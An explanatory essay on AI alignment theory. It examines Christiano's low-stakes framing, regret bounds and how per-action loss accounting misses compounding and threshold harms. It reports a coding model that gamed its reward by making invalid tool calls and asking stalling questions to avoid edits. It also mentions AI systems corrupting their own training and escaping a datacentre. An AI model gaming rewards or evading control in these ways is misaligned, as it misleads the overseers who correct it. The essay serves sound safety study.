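# When Small AI Errors Add Up to More Than Their Sum: Compounding Harm and the Limits of Per-Action Loss Accounting

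## Low-stakes settings and the additive account of harm

AI alignment is the branch of AI research that aims to make AI systems try to do what people want. Much of it deals with supervision, in which an overseer (a person, another model or a fixed procedure) scores a system's actions and training makes the high-scoring kinds of action more frequent. No overseer catches every error, so it matters how much damage an uncaught error can do. A program that misfiles an email wastes a minute of somebody's time, but one that opens the wrong valve in a chemical plant may do harm that no later training can undo.

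The additive account of harm treats total harm as the sum of small losses, one per action. On this account, if no single action by a system like the mail sorter can do much damage, and developers keep training the system while it is in use, errors become rarer and the total damage stays small relative to the amount of work done. The mathematics comes from online learning, a part of machine-learning theory with roots in the game theory of the 1950s.

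### Online learning and regret

In machine learning, a model usually learns from a set of examples and then goes into use unchanged. In online learning, the two stages alternate. The learner makes a decision, observes the resulting loss, adjusts, and decides again. *Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) introduces the subject with a guessing game. In each round, an opponent picks a secret number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the opponent reveals it. The player's loss is the square of the difference between the guess and the number.

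Suppose the opponent's numbers are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, and the player always guesses the average of the numbers so far, starting from 0.5. The guesses are then 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and their squared errors are 0.09, 0.16, 0 and 0, for a total loss of 0.25. Somebody who knew the whole sequence in advance but had to make the same guess every time would have chosen 0.6, for a total loss of 0.08. The difference, 0.17, is the player's regret, which is the gap between a learner's loss and the loss of some chosen standard of comparison. A total loss of zero would be an unfair standard, because the opponent can vary the numbers so much that nobody could predict them.

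The averaging player does well in this game no matter how hostile the opponent is. Orabona proves that regret after T rounds is at most 4 + 4 ln T, which is about 22 after 100 rounds and about 41 after 10,000. Per round, the limit falls from 0.22 to 0.004. The bound is this low because an average of many numbers hardly changes when one more is added. The extra loss in round t is at most 4/t, and the sum of these terms grows very slowly.

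With other losses, making the choice that would have been best so far can fail badly. Orabona gives a case in which the decision is any number between −1 and 1, and the loss is that number multiplied by a factor whose sign the opponent flips each round. The best choice so far then swings between the two extremes and is wrong for the next round, so the learner loses a full unit nearly every round. Choosing 0 throughout would have lost nothing. Online gradient descent avoids this failure by moving the decision only a short step each round, in the direction that would have lowered the latest loss. Its regret grows no faster than √T if the losses are convex (the straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph) and their slopes are bounded. No method can guarantee a better rate for convex losses in general, as Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note in *Universal Online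 Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*.

All of this requires a limit on the loss from any single decision, and the theory assumes one from the start. Hazan (2019) explains in *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* that without a limit, an opponent could keep shrinking the scale of the losses so that the learner could never make up for the first one.

### The definition and the bound

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, applied these ideas to the supervision of AI in 2021. He defined a setting as low-stakes when no small number of a system's decisions matters much, so that only its average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. In a high-stakes setting, one or a few decisions can cause unacceptable harm. The definition identifies a research problem to solve first and is not meant as a description of the world. In an interview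 with Daniel Filan, Christiano described setting aside fast-acting catastrophes to study the difficulties that remain.

Formally, a system receives inputs x[1] to x[T] and produces decisions y[1] to y[T]. Let U[t](y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step (the "aligned continuation"). The stake bound ρ is the most that the choice of a single output can change U[t]. Training lags behind use by a latency of k steps, so developers have time to train on everything up to step t before the system makes decision t + k. The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where O means "up to a constant factor". *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition and bound.

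Take ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, and ignore the constant. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the bound is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units of utility, or 0.1 per decision. A system that did the worst possible thing every time could lose 10,000. With ρ and k unchanged, longer use brings the average down:

| Decisions (T) | Bound on total loss | Bound per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
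| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The guarantee in the first row rules nothing out, since even the worst possible system loses no more than 100 units in 100 decisions. It becomes informative only once T exceeds k². The total in the middle column never stops growing. Christiano's observation that the gap is eventually small is right when the value a system produces grows with the number of its decisions, as it does for a mail sorter, but wrong when the stock of value is fixed. If there are only 10,000 units to lose, the bound permits the loss of everything after a million decisions.

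The product ρk is roughly the damage a system can do before the first correction takes effect. In the example it is 10 units, which is trivial if a million are at stake. If only 20 are at stake, the system can destroy half of them before any retraining happens, and a bound of 1,000 units is fifty times the total. The bound can reach the total even when ρk is a small fraction of it. With a million units at stake and ρ = 1,000, ρk is 1 per cent of the total, but the bound over 10,000 decisions equals the whole million.

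For convex losses, Christiano's formula overstates how much regret delay must add. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, build on an older method that runs k copies of the learner in rotation. Each copy makes every k-th decision, so it has the result of its last decision before it makes the next. Ten copies that make 1,000 decisions each have a regret of about 32 each, or 316 in total, whereas k√T gives 1,000. Qiu and colleagues obtain the same order of regret, √(kT) for a constant delay, from a single learner. Joulani and colleagues found that delay matters even less when the inputs are random draws from an unchanging source, because it then only adds a term to the regret.

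### What continued training achieves

A regret bound is attractive mainly because it requires no assumption about where the inputs come from. A system trained once, on old data, may fail when its inputs change, so its developers have to foresee the awkward cases. Hazan gives spam filtering as an example of a task where they can't, because spammers keep changing their messages. Online training continues during deployment, on the decisions the system is actually making, so developers don't have to foresee these cases. The system does badly on new inputs for a while, but the new data enter the training set and its behaviour adapts. If the stakes are low, its mistakes in the meantime do little harm.

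Some commercial systems already work this way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that its developers retrain on live users' reactions through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards good behaviour. In each cycle of about five hours, they convert billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions into rewards, adjust the model, test it for regressions and release the new version. In a comparison on live traffic, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent.

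The latency k is counted in decisions, and a popular product can make an enormous number of them in five hours, all before its model has been updated in response to the first. For such a product, k = 10 is far too small, and ρ would have to be tiny for ρk to stay modest.

### What the bound assumes

A learner with low regret does well by the score it receives, so the score needs to be right. The Composer developers ran into this problem twice. They had been discarding training examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool such as a file reader, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, and its rate of editing fell. Jackson and colleagues fixed the first fault by counting invalid calls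 as failures and the second by changing the reward. People had to notice both faults, because online training was working properly on a bad objective and would not have fixed either one by itself.

They also had time to notice, which is another assumption. Christiano's definition excludes worlds in which AI systems could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from humans. If systems try to do either, retraining has to change their behaviour before anything irreversible happens. This is a condition on a system's surroundings, and improving the learning algorithm alone does not satisfy it.

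The √T guarantee for gradient descent has been proved for convex losses, but the losses of neural networks are not convex, so training can settle on a mediocre network when a much better one exists. Christiano offered only a heuristic argument for this case. If training misses the best network, aligned and unaligned models are both handicapped, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method already requires an explanation of why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano took this to be most of what a regret bound needs. The experiments Christiano knew of were broadly consistent with this argument, though contrary evidence would have been a reason to revise it.

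The argument is plausible, but changing the standard of comparison has a drawback. The best model that training can find may still be worse than the clerks it replaced, and low regret against that model would not rule this out.

*Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial proof by deriving regret bounds for the online training of deep networks. The proof uses the fact that a very wide network has a nearly convex loss as long as its weights stay close to their random starting values. The width that the regret theorem requires grows as the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so ten examples would need roughly 10³⁶ units in a layer, ignoring constants and other factors. For networks of the size people build, the case for the bound is still Christiano's heuristic argument.

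### Harm that adds up and harm that does more

Harm from a set of actions is additive when it equals the sum of the harms that each action would do alone. A cashier who gives ten pence too much change a hundred times costs the shop ten pounds, regardless of which customers receive it or in what order. Harm is superadditive when it exceeds that sum. For two actions A and B, this means H(A and B) > H(A) + H(B), where H is the harm. Losing a front-door key is a small nuisance if a neighbour has the spare, as is the neighbour losing the spare while the householder still has the key. If both keys are lost, the householder is locked out and needs a locksmith.

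Christiano's U[t] can handle the example of the keys in principle. It values each output given everything that has already happened, so the second loss counts in full, and total regret still splits exactly into one term per decision. But the second term is large, so a stake bound estimated while the spare was safe at the neighbour's is no longer correct.

Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on the order and content of earlier events, including small ones. For example, the first few people to cross a new lawn leave a faint line in the grass. Others follow it, and after a year there is a bare track that would be somewhere else if the first week had gone slightly differently. Irreversibility means that no later action can restore an earlier state, as when someone deletes the only copy of a wedding photograph. Retraining is of limited use here because it changes only what the model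 does afterward. It can stop a photo-sorting program from deleting more pictures, but it can't recover the ones already deleted.

Christiano warned that a low-stakes world can still go wrong. In the interview with Filan, the default picture of failure is not a sudden revolt but a world that "will gradually drift off the rails" while humans understand less and less of what is going on. Christiano compared them to a rich man whose subordinates take his instructions but somehow never get anything done. The 2021 definition came with a similar warning about a society with so many safeguards around its infrastructure and government that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision there can do much damage, but if people cannot understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still get worse through a thousand tiny changes, each beyond human understanding.

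## What a per-action loss has to measure

Even when a society declines through a thousand tiny changes, the total harm is the sum of the losses from each action. This holds however the actions interact, as long as each loss measures the fall in long-run value that the action causes. Additive accounting goes wrong because overseers usually measure something easier.

### Why the charges add up

Christiano's 2021 proposal contains a short proof. It uses U[t](y), the value of output y at step t given an aligned continuation. Write y[t] for the system's actual output and y*[t] for what an aligned model would have output in the same position. The charge for step t is

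charge[t] = U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t])

Both terms assume the same history before step t and aligned behaviour after it, so the charge isolates the effect of one output.

The proof needs only one further observation, that U[t+1](y*[t+1]) = U[t](y[t]). On the left, the system has acted as it really did up to step t and is aligned from step t + 1 onward. The right-hand side describes the same course of events in different notation. Over three steps, the charges are

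U[1](y*[1]) − U[1](y[1]) + U[2](y*[2]) − U[2](y[2]) + U[3](y*[3]) − U[3](y[3])

The second term cancels the third and the fourth cancels the fifth. This leaves the regret, which is the utility of a system that was aligned throughout, U[1](y*[1]), minus the utility that the real system achieved, U[3](y[3]). The sum telescopes in this way for any number of steps.

Chance events, such as a storm between two steps, can lower the value of everything that follows through no fault of the system. In a single run, they add a term to the sum, but that term averages zero, so the identity is exact in expectation. A charge can also be negative, because the aligned model is only a standard of comparison and the system may sometimes do better.

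The argument holds however harms combine. Utility can depend on the order of events, or drop to zero at the hundredth error, and the terms still cancel. The order does affect how much loss is assigned to each person. In the door key example, if the householder and the neighbour had lost their keys in the opposite order, the large loss assigned to the second lost key would have moved from one person to the other, and the total would have stayed the same.

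Reinforcement learning has had this identity since at least 2002. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, compare two policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The advantage of an action is the long-run value of taking it once and then following a given policy, minus the value of following that policy all along. Let R be the real system's policy and M the aligned model's. Their performance difference lemma is then

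value of R − value of M = (average of A_M) / (1 − γ)

Here A_M is the advantage of an action when M takes over afterward. The average runs over the states and actions that occur while R is in control, with later ones counting for less at a rate set by the discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1. Apart from a scaling constant, A_M is Christiano's charge with the sign reversed. Kakade and Langford also use the same proof, adding and subtracting M's value at every state R visits and then regrouping the terms. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits them with one of the first statements of the lemma. Versions for tasks of fixed length, such as the one in *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2026), need no discounting and are closest to Christiano's sum.

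The lemma takes its values from one policy and its states from the other. An overseer can get either half wrong.

### Visible quality and lost value

Suppose an AI system waters a young orchard that will be worth 100 units at maturity. It skips the watering three weeks in a row. Each week an overseer sees a few wilted leaves in photographs and deducts one unit. A gardener who took over after the first missed week could still grow an orchard worth 90 units. After the second, the best result would be 60, and after the third the trees are dead.

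| Week | Loss the overseer sees | Value with proper care from then on | Drop in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 3 | | 100 |

Both columns of losses add up, but the overseer has recorded only 3 per cent of the harm. Multiplying the scores by a constant wouldn't correct them, because three identical scores stand for drops of 10, 30 and 60. The scores also give a false stake bound, implying that no decision matters by more than 1 unit, although the third mattered by 60.

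Training on these scores can make the problem worse. If each skipped watering saves water worth 2 units and the overseer sees only 1 unit of loss, skipping appears to gain 1 unit, so training makes it more frequent.

Overseers have good reasons to score what they can see. The developers of the Composer coding model train it on users' reactions, which arrive within hours, but the problems caused by a badly structured program may take months to appear. Even a careful reading of these early reactions cannot reveal problems that have not appeared.

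Imitation learning, where a system learns a task from an expert, has a way to measure the right quantity directly. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) describes AggreVaTe, an extension of DAgger, a method that penalizes the learner for disagreeing with the expert whether or not the disagreement matters. In AggreVaTe, the learner performs the task up to a random moment, tries an action and hands control to the expert, who finishes the task. The action's score is the cost that accumulates from then on. This carries out the aligned continuation in practice, with the expert as the aligned model.

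According to *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018), a learner trained with this method has a total cost on a task of T steps that exceeds the expert's by at most T times the sum of two errors. One is the learner's average regret, which shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training rounds. The other depends on how the best policy available to the learner compares with the expert.

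But AggreVaTe needs an expert who can finish the task, and a task that can be repeated many times. In the orchard example, a gardener would have to take over for years after each sampled decision, with a new orchard each time, and most of the AI decisions that worry people are even harder to repeat.

### Heaven or Hell

The other half of the lemma concerns the states on which an overseer judges the system. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell in advance which is which.

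Marcus Hutter posed the problem in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In one possible world, an agent whose first output is 0 receives a credit at every step, and one whose first output is 1 never receives any. In the other world, the results of the two outputs are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot be sure of doing well, and no learning method will help, because the agent can find out only after its first output has already determined its credits.

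Theorists have often responded by changing the measure. Hutter proposed following the agent's own history and counting its wrong decisions, so that the fatal first output counts as one error rather than T lost credits. He considered this fairer in a sense, because the agent had too little information to choose correctly. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it doesn't measure the credits the agent still loses.

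He, Zhou and Gu (2020), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs*, use a measure with a similar effect. At each state the agent reaches, they subtract the value of the agent's own policy from the best value achievable from there, then add up the differences. Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step from the second step on, Hell gives none, and γ is 0.99. An agent that goes to Hell incurs a regret of 99 at the first step, the discounted value of Heaven, and zero from then on. After 10,000 steps it has lost 9,999 units of reward, but its regret is still 99, or about 0.01 per step. He, Zhou and Gu acknowledge that an agent may enter bad states early and never get out, so a good regret bound does not ensure that it learns a good policy. They call this the fundamental limitation of online learning in their setting.

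Plaut and colleagues describe such measures as defining regret relative to prior errors. The comparison never considers whether a better policy would have reached better states, so an agent in Hell counts as a success. They compare the agent with a mentor instead, with each following its own path from the same start, and the agent in Hell then has a regret of T − 1. (They also obtain a learning guarantee, by letting the agent ask the mentor for help.)

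They split this regret into two parts. Action-based regret is the immediate reward the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states the agent reaches. State-based regret is the rest, the reward lost by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached. For the agent in Hell, all T − 1 units are state-based. In the orchard, the wilted leaves account for 3 units of action-based regret, and the other 97 units are state-based. An overseer who scores immediate quality is therefore correctly measuring action-based regret.

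Christiano's charges do better over a complete run, because the first step carries the full loss. Every later charge is correctly zero, because nothing the agent does after the first step can matter. But an audit that began at the second step would show a perfect record and a stake bound of zero, so Hell would count as the lowest-stakes setting possible. A run of tiny losses may therefore mean either that a system is behaving well or that it has little left to damage.

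The same problem arises in the basic theory of online learning, where standard regret holds the past fixed and measures only whether a different action would have done better in each round. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) construct an opponent that sets every loss after the first round to 1 if the player's first action was a particular one, and to 0 otherwise. A player who chooses between two actions by tossing a coin has an expected loss of about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The standard regret is zero, because the alternative action would have produced the same loss in each round. Arora and colleagues point out that a learner can cheat by finding an action that provokes the opponent into punishing every option equally and then repeating it. Such a learner has only learned "to make its competitors look bad", but its regret stops growing.

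Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret, which compares the player's loss with the loss it would have suffered had it played differently from the start and the opponent had reacted accordingly. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) adopts the same standard for opponents that adapt. Guarantees on policy regret are weaker. Arora and colleagues prove that no player can keep policy regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, T, against every opponent with an unlimited memory. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of rounds, the player can repeat each action long enough for older effects to fade, and a regret of order √T becomes a policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, that is about 464 instead of 100. Low regret can therefore be informative when the effects of mistakes fade reasonably quickly.

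### Errors that cost nothing when they happen

Christiano's valuation has its own gap, even if an overseer can calculate every charge perfectly. Suppose an AI system that runs a company's computers switches off the nightly backup. An aligned system taking over then would soon switch it back on, and would not delete the customer database in the meantime. The value of the aligned continuation hardly falls, so the charge for switching off the backup is close to zero. Weeks later the same system, still unaligned, deletes the database. With a backup, the deletion would have been a small nuisance. Without one, it causes a loss of 100 units, all of which is charged to the deletion.

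The total is correct, but training on these charges gives the system almost no reason to leave backups alone. Preventing the harm then depends entirely on training it not to delete databases, and it may get very few chances to learn that.

An alternative is to value each action by how the system itself is likely to behave afterward. Suppose it deletes the database by mistake once in every 1,000 decisions, and the backup stays off for 500 decisions. The chance of at least one deletion is 1 − 0.999^500, or 39 per cent, so switching off the backup has an expected loss of about 39 units. This is a much better signal for training, but it can't measure total harm. Kakade and Langford note in a proof that a policy's average advantage over itself is zero in every state, so if each action is scored against the system's own expected future, the losses average zero no matter how bad the system is.

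Developers could decide which actions to discourage by measuring each action's loss given how the system is expected to behave afterward, and calculate the total loss by assuming that it acts as intended after each action. Another possibility is to count losing the ability to reverse course as a loss in itself, which economists would call a loss of option value.

A defender of the additive account can correctly reply that disabling the backup matters little if training soon makes deletions rare, but this assumes that training will succeed before a deletion happens without a backup. Meanwhile, a step with a loss close to zero has made the setting high-stakes by raising the damage that the system's next decision can do from almost nothing to 100 units. Formally, ρ covers every step, so it was 100 all along, but developers who estimated it at launch, with the backups running, would have found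 a small number and called the setting low-stakes.

### Two kinds of delay

Christiano's latency k covers the wait for retraining, but developers can train only on results they already have. If the harm from a decision becomes visible d decisions later, the first model whose training reflects that harm will act about k + d decisions after the original one.

In the earlier example with ρ = 1, k = 10 and T = 10,000, Christiano's formula gave a bound of 1,000 units. If harm takes another 1,000 decisions to show, replacing k with k + d raises the bound to 101,000, ten times the most that any system could lose. Sharper results exist for convex losses, where regret grows with the square root of the delay, and there the bound rises from about 316 units to about 3,200, or 0.32 per decision. Even these results require that the true loss is eventually observed and attributed to the decision that caused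 it, but years later nobody may be able to tell which of ten thousand small choices weakened a company.

Retraining more often shortens k but does not change d. It may even do harm if the early scores are misleading. A developer who retrains every five hours will complete more than 860 training cycles in six months. If a flaw takes six months to appear and looks like good work until then, each of those cycles can reinforce it. The error may also grow before anyone notices it, so the loss eventually observed can be larger than the one the system originally caused.

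### Charges that nobody can compute

Christiano did not assume that anyone could calculate U[t], because the best decision may depend on hard empirical facts on which no feedback arrives for years. He therefore asked only that the system do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, meaning according to the best beliefs available at the time, rather than in every possible sequence of events.

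This helps a good deal with delay. A gardener who knows what drought does to young trees can assign a loss of 10 units to the first skipped watering immediately, without waiting for the harvest. The estimates don't have to be precise. If each is off by about 1 unit in a random direction, the errors largely cancel and typically add up to around 100 units over 10,000 decisions. But if every estimate is too low by just 0.1 unit, the errors don't cancel, and the total misses 1,000 units of harm over the same decisions, as much as the whole regret bound in the example. This is why Christiano's argument requires an unbiased estimate of each action's value.

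Our own beliefs always look unbiased to us, since we would raise any estimate we knew was too low. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some common practice does 1 unit of hidden damage per use, and a 90 per cent chance that it is harmless. The expected damage is 0.1 units per use, so if the benefit is 0.2 units, the practice is worth adopting. An aligned model with the same beliefs would adopt it too, so regret in subjective expectation is zero. Each use is a small decision, but together they amount to one large bet because they all rest on the same belief. After 10,000 uses, the company has either gained 2,000 units or lost 8,000.

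An aligned system can be wrong about the world, and alignment research can't be expected to eliminate ignorance. Christiano defends the subjective standard on these grounds in *Towards formalizing universality*. He argues that people worry about AI safety because they expect something bad to happen, so a technique that removes the reason for that expectation has dealt with the original problem, although bad things may still happen. He also concedes that this conclusion depends on whose beliefs are used. A company's engineers may sincerely expect their product to serve its users well, and the users may have grounds to disagree.

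The reply is weakest where the system knows more than its overseer. If the system can tell that the trees are dying and the overseer can't, the overseer's honest expectation is a poor guide to the value of the system's actions, and training will favour actions whose harm the overseer underestimates. Christiano proposes looking for an overseer whose beliefs people would trust over any they could attribute to the system, even after learning what both believe. He calls this property universality, but he offers only a preliminary definition and thinks that none of the practical procedures he lists would plausibly achieve it without additional mechanisms.

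## Harm that appears only after enough errors

In the orchard, every skipped watering did some damage, even if the overseer saw little of it. Other disasters happen only when many things go wrong together, and most of the errors that lead to them do no damage. Suppose a power station has 100 safety devices, any one of which is enough to prevent an explosion. An AI system maintains the station and occasionally leaves a device switched off by mistake. Nobody notices, so the device stays off. An explosion would do 100 units of harm.

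Christiano's accounting assigns each of the first 99 errors a loss of zero, because a system that behaved properly from then on would never switch off the last device. It assigns the 100th error all 100 units. These losses add up to the right total, but the stake bound ρ equals the whole loss. Formally, the station was therefore a high-stakes setting from the day it opened, although the system could make 99 errors there without hurting anyone.

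Charging 1 unit for each disabled device instead would reduce the largest charge to 1, and the charges would still total 100 if the station exploded. But if the system stopped after 60 errors, they would total 60 for a loss of zero. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, rejects this kind of accounting for a similar reason. If five people together save 25 lives when four would have been enough, dividing the credit equally gives each of them five lives. A fifth rescuer would then seem justified in joining the group and leaving somebody else to die, even though the group did not need a fifth member.

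### An unknown threshold

Engineers rarely know exactly how many failures a system can absorb. Suppose the station explodes when the number of disabled devices reaches a threshold that is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100. Before the station opens, each error has a 1 in 100 chance of setting off the explosion, so its expected loss is 1 unit. This looks like an ordinary low-stakes setting, in which a hundred small errors each cause a loss of 1 unit.

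But every harmless error rules out one possible threshold. After 50 harmless errors, the threshold must be between 51 and 100, so the next error has a 1 in 50 chance of causing the explosion.

| Harmless errors so far | Chance that the next error causes the explosion | Expected cost of the next error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 50 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| 75 | 1 in 25 | 4 |
| 90 | 1 in 10 | 10 |
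| 99 | certain | 100 |

In general, if K is the threshold and L the loss, the expected cost of the m-th error, given that nothing has happened yet, is

L × P(K = m) / P(K ≥ m)

Statisticians call the fraction the hazard rate. In this example the whole expression equals 100/(101 − m).

The two ways of assigning a loss to each error agree on average. Only one station in ten reaches its 91st error without exploding, so a loss of 10 units assigned to that error averages 1 unit per station. For a single station, the assigned losses can differ greatly from the actual loss. A station that survives 99 errors has been assigned about 419 units of loss in total but has lost nothing.

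The setting has become high-stakes without any visible event. Just before the system's 91st error, the station runs as well as it did on the first day, and the mistakes are the same kind as before. Developers who estimated the stake bound at launch would have put it at 1 unit, but a single error now has an expected loss of 10 units.

Someone who believed that each error had the same unknown chance of causing an explosion, independent of the others, would take every harmless error as further evidence that errors are safe. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate for that case, gives the 91st error a 1 in 92 chance of causing an explosion, which is an expected loss of about 1.1 units. The same 90 harmless errors can support an estimate of 1.1 units or 10, depending on how the station works.

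The expected harm from each further error therefore does not always rise. Kagan mentions a case in which each act has a fixed chance of triggering the harm, whatever anybody else does. If each error at the station had an independent 1 in 100 chance of causing the explosion, the next error would add 1 unit of expected harm however many had come before, and the additive account would be right. The hazard could also fall. If the threshold was either below 10 or out of reach, ten harmless errors would show that it was out of reach. The hazard rises when errors use up a limited reserve, such as a stock of working safety devices.

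Online training doesn't replenish that reserve. Suppose the system learns well enough to make only √T errors in its first T decisions. After 10,000 decisions, its overall error rate is 1 per cent, its current rate is about half that, and both are falling. But the station has already exploded, because the system has made 100 errors.

### The expected harm of a single act

Moral philosophers have debated the same problem in discussions of collective harm. Under consequentialism, acts are right or wrong because of their results, so it is hard to explain why an act that makes no difference is wrong, even when many such acts together do great damage. Kagan answers that an act that probably makes no difference may still have a substantial expected harm.

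The main example is buying a chicken from a supermarket butcher who orders another crate of 25 each time customers have bought 25. Most purchases have no effect on the chickens, but one in 25 triggers an order, which sends 25 more birds to a factory farm. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the suffering of 25 chickens, so the expected harm is equal to the suffering of one chicken. The size of the crate cancels out, so the customer doesn't need to know it. More generally, if n acts together cause a harm B and one of them triggers it, the expected harm of each act is B/n, which is also the average harm per act.

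Kagan then corrects a simplification. If exactly 25 customers buy a chicken, any one of them, including the first, could have prevented the order by staying at home. Each made a difference of 25 chickens, so the differences add up to 625, although only 25 chickens suffer. If 67 customers buy one, the butcher orders two crates whatever any single customer does, so the differences add up to zero, although 50 chickens suffer. A customer's expected harm depends on the chance that the day's total will be an exact multiple of 25. With no information about the total, that chance is 1 in 25, so the expected harm is still one chicken.

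Investigating AI errors one at a time after the fact can miss the harm they cause together. If the station's threshold was 50 and the system made 67 errors before anyone looked, avoiding any single error would not have prevented the explosion. An investigator who checked each error separately would therefore conclude that the explosion did not depend on it. Christiano's charges avoid this problem because they take the errors in order, so the whole loss is assigned to the 50th.

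Kagan also considers whether every act in a harmful series could be harmless. In his example, a victim is wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. The victim feels no pain when all the switches are off but is in agony when all of them are on. Kagan argues that such a series is impossible. If each state felt the same as the one before it, the victim would deny being in pain at the first switch and at every later one, including the thousandth, when the victim is in agony.

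Hedden reaches much the same conclusion in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* but allows that the victim may never notice a change. If A is exactly as painful as B, and B is exactly as painful as C, then A is exactly as painful as C, so at least one switch must change the pain. But a person may be unable to tell A from B or B from C and still easily tell A from C.

An overseer who compares each state of the world only with the previous one can record 1,000 losses of zero while things go from fine to terrible. Comparing the current state with the original one would reveal the change. This failure can occur even if the harm itself has no threshold, because the overseer can't detect changes below a certain size.

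### Buffers

Kagan concedes that expected harm equals average harm only if the person acting has no special information. If a reliable source told a customer that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day, the customer's own purchase, the 67th, would have an expected harm of zero.

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually do have such information, because they know that supply chains contain buffers. Richard, the seller in Budolfson's example, prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the rest in a stove. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000, the next print run will be 25,000. One more sale could therefore lead to 5,000 more shirts, but it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so to add one shirt on average. If monthly sales follow a bell curve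 around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. Real sales may be less regular than a bell curve, but the chance would have to be more than ten million times greater to reach 1 in 5,000.

Budolfson argues that the probability of triggering a harm depends mainly on the distance to the threshold, and much less on the number of people acting. Similarly, a single vote is far less likely to decide an election when one candidate has a reliable lead. Budolfson thinks meat production resembles the T-shirt business. Wholesalers sell surplus meat for dog food, and ranchers respond to bad prices by feeding their cattle less, so the effect of one customer's choice is lost in the supply chain.

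Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds without removing them. They usually space the thresholds farther apart, so each one is harder to reach but has a larger effect when reached. Some of that effect may be delayed, since lower profits this year leave ranchers with less money to invest next year. Hedden also doubts that anyone knows enough about the global chicken trade to say how far away the next threshold is. As people learn more, the expected effect of a typical act usually falls, because most acts are nowhere near a threshold, but it rises for the few that are right at one.

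The two sides describe the power station at different stages of knowledge. Before anyone knows the threshold or the number of errors so far, each error has an expected harm of 1 unit, as in Kagan's argument. An engineer who has counted ten errors and knows that the station can absorb 60 can ignore the next one, as Budolfson would. If the count is 60, the next error causes 100 units of harm. Better information shows which errors cause the harm, but it doesn't reduce the average harm per error.

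Budolfson's reply is stronger for AI systems than for chicken purchases in one respect. Hedden allows that an act's expected effect could be tiny if someone arranged a supply chain to keep demand well away from the thresholds, but sees little reason to expect this in a market with many independent producers. Safety engineers do keep systems well away from thresholds, by estimating how many errors a system will make and building in a margin several times as large.

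A buffer can protect against an unlimited number of errors if it refills and the errors are spread out. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's unsold shirts disintegrate within a month, so a busy March does not bring April any closer to the threshold. At the power station, the devices stay off, so the buffer never refills and only postpones the harm.

Judging an act also differs from judging a policy. According to *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), the strongest reasons for thinking that one person's effort is pointless are usually reasons for thinking that everybody's combined effort would be pointless too. An overseer who scores one action is like a single shopper judging one purchase, but the developer who deploys the system chooses all of its actions at once. The policy and each action are safe if the buffer can absorb all the errors the system is likely to make. Otherwise, a score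 of zero for each action does not justify the policy.

### Counting errors in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute sketch one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. Developers train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right and a human, or a model of one, judges the result. Three of the sketch's four key claims are that the agent has learned to debate well, that good debating makes it honest most of the time, and that online training keeps it that way. The fourth is that a few remaining errors cannot produce an unacceptable outcome.

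The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it runs for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. In that time it does one or two weeks' worth of human work. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The sketch covers three dangers (false research, malicious code and the agent's escape) and works through the first.

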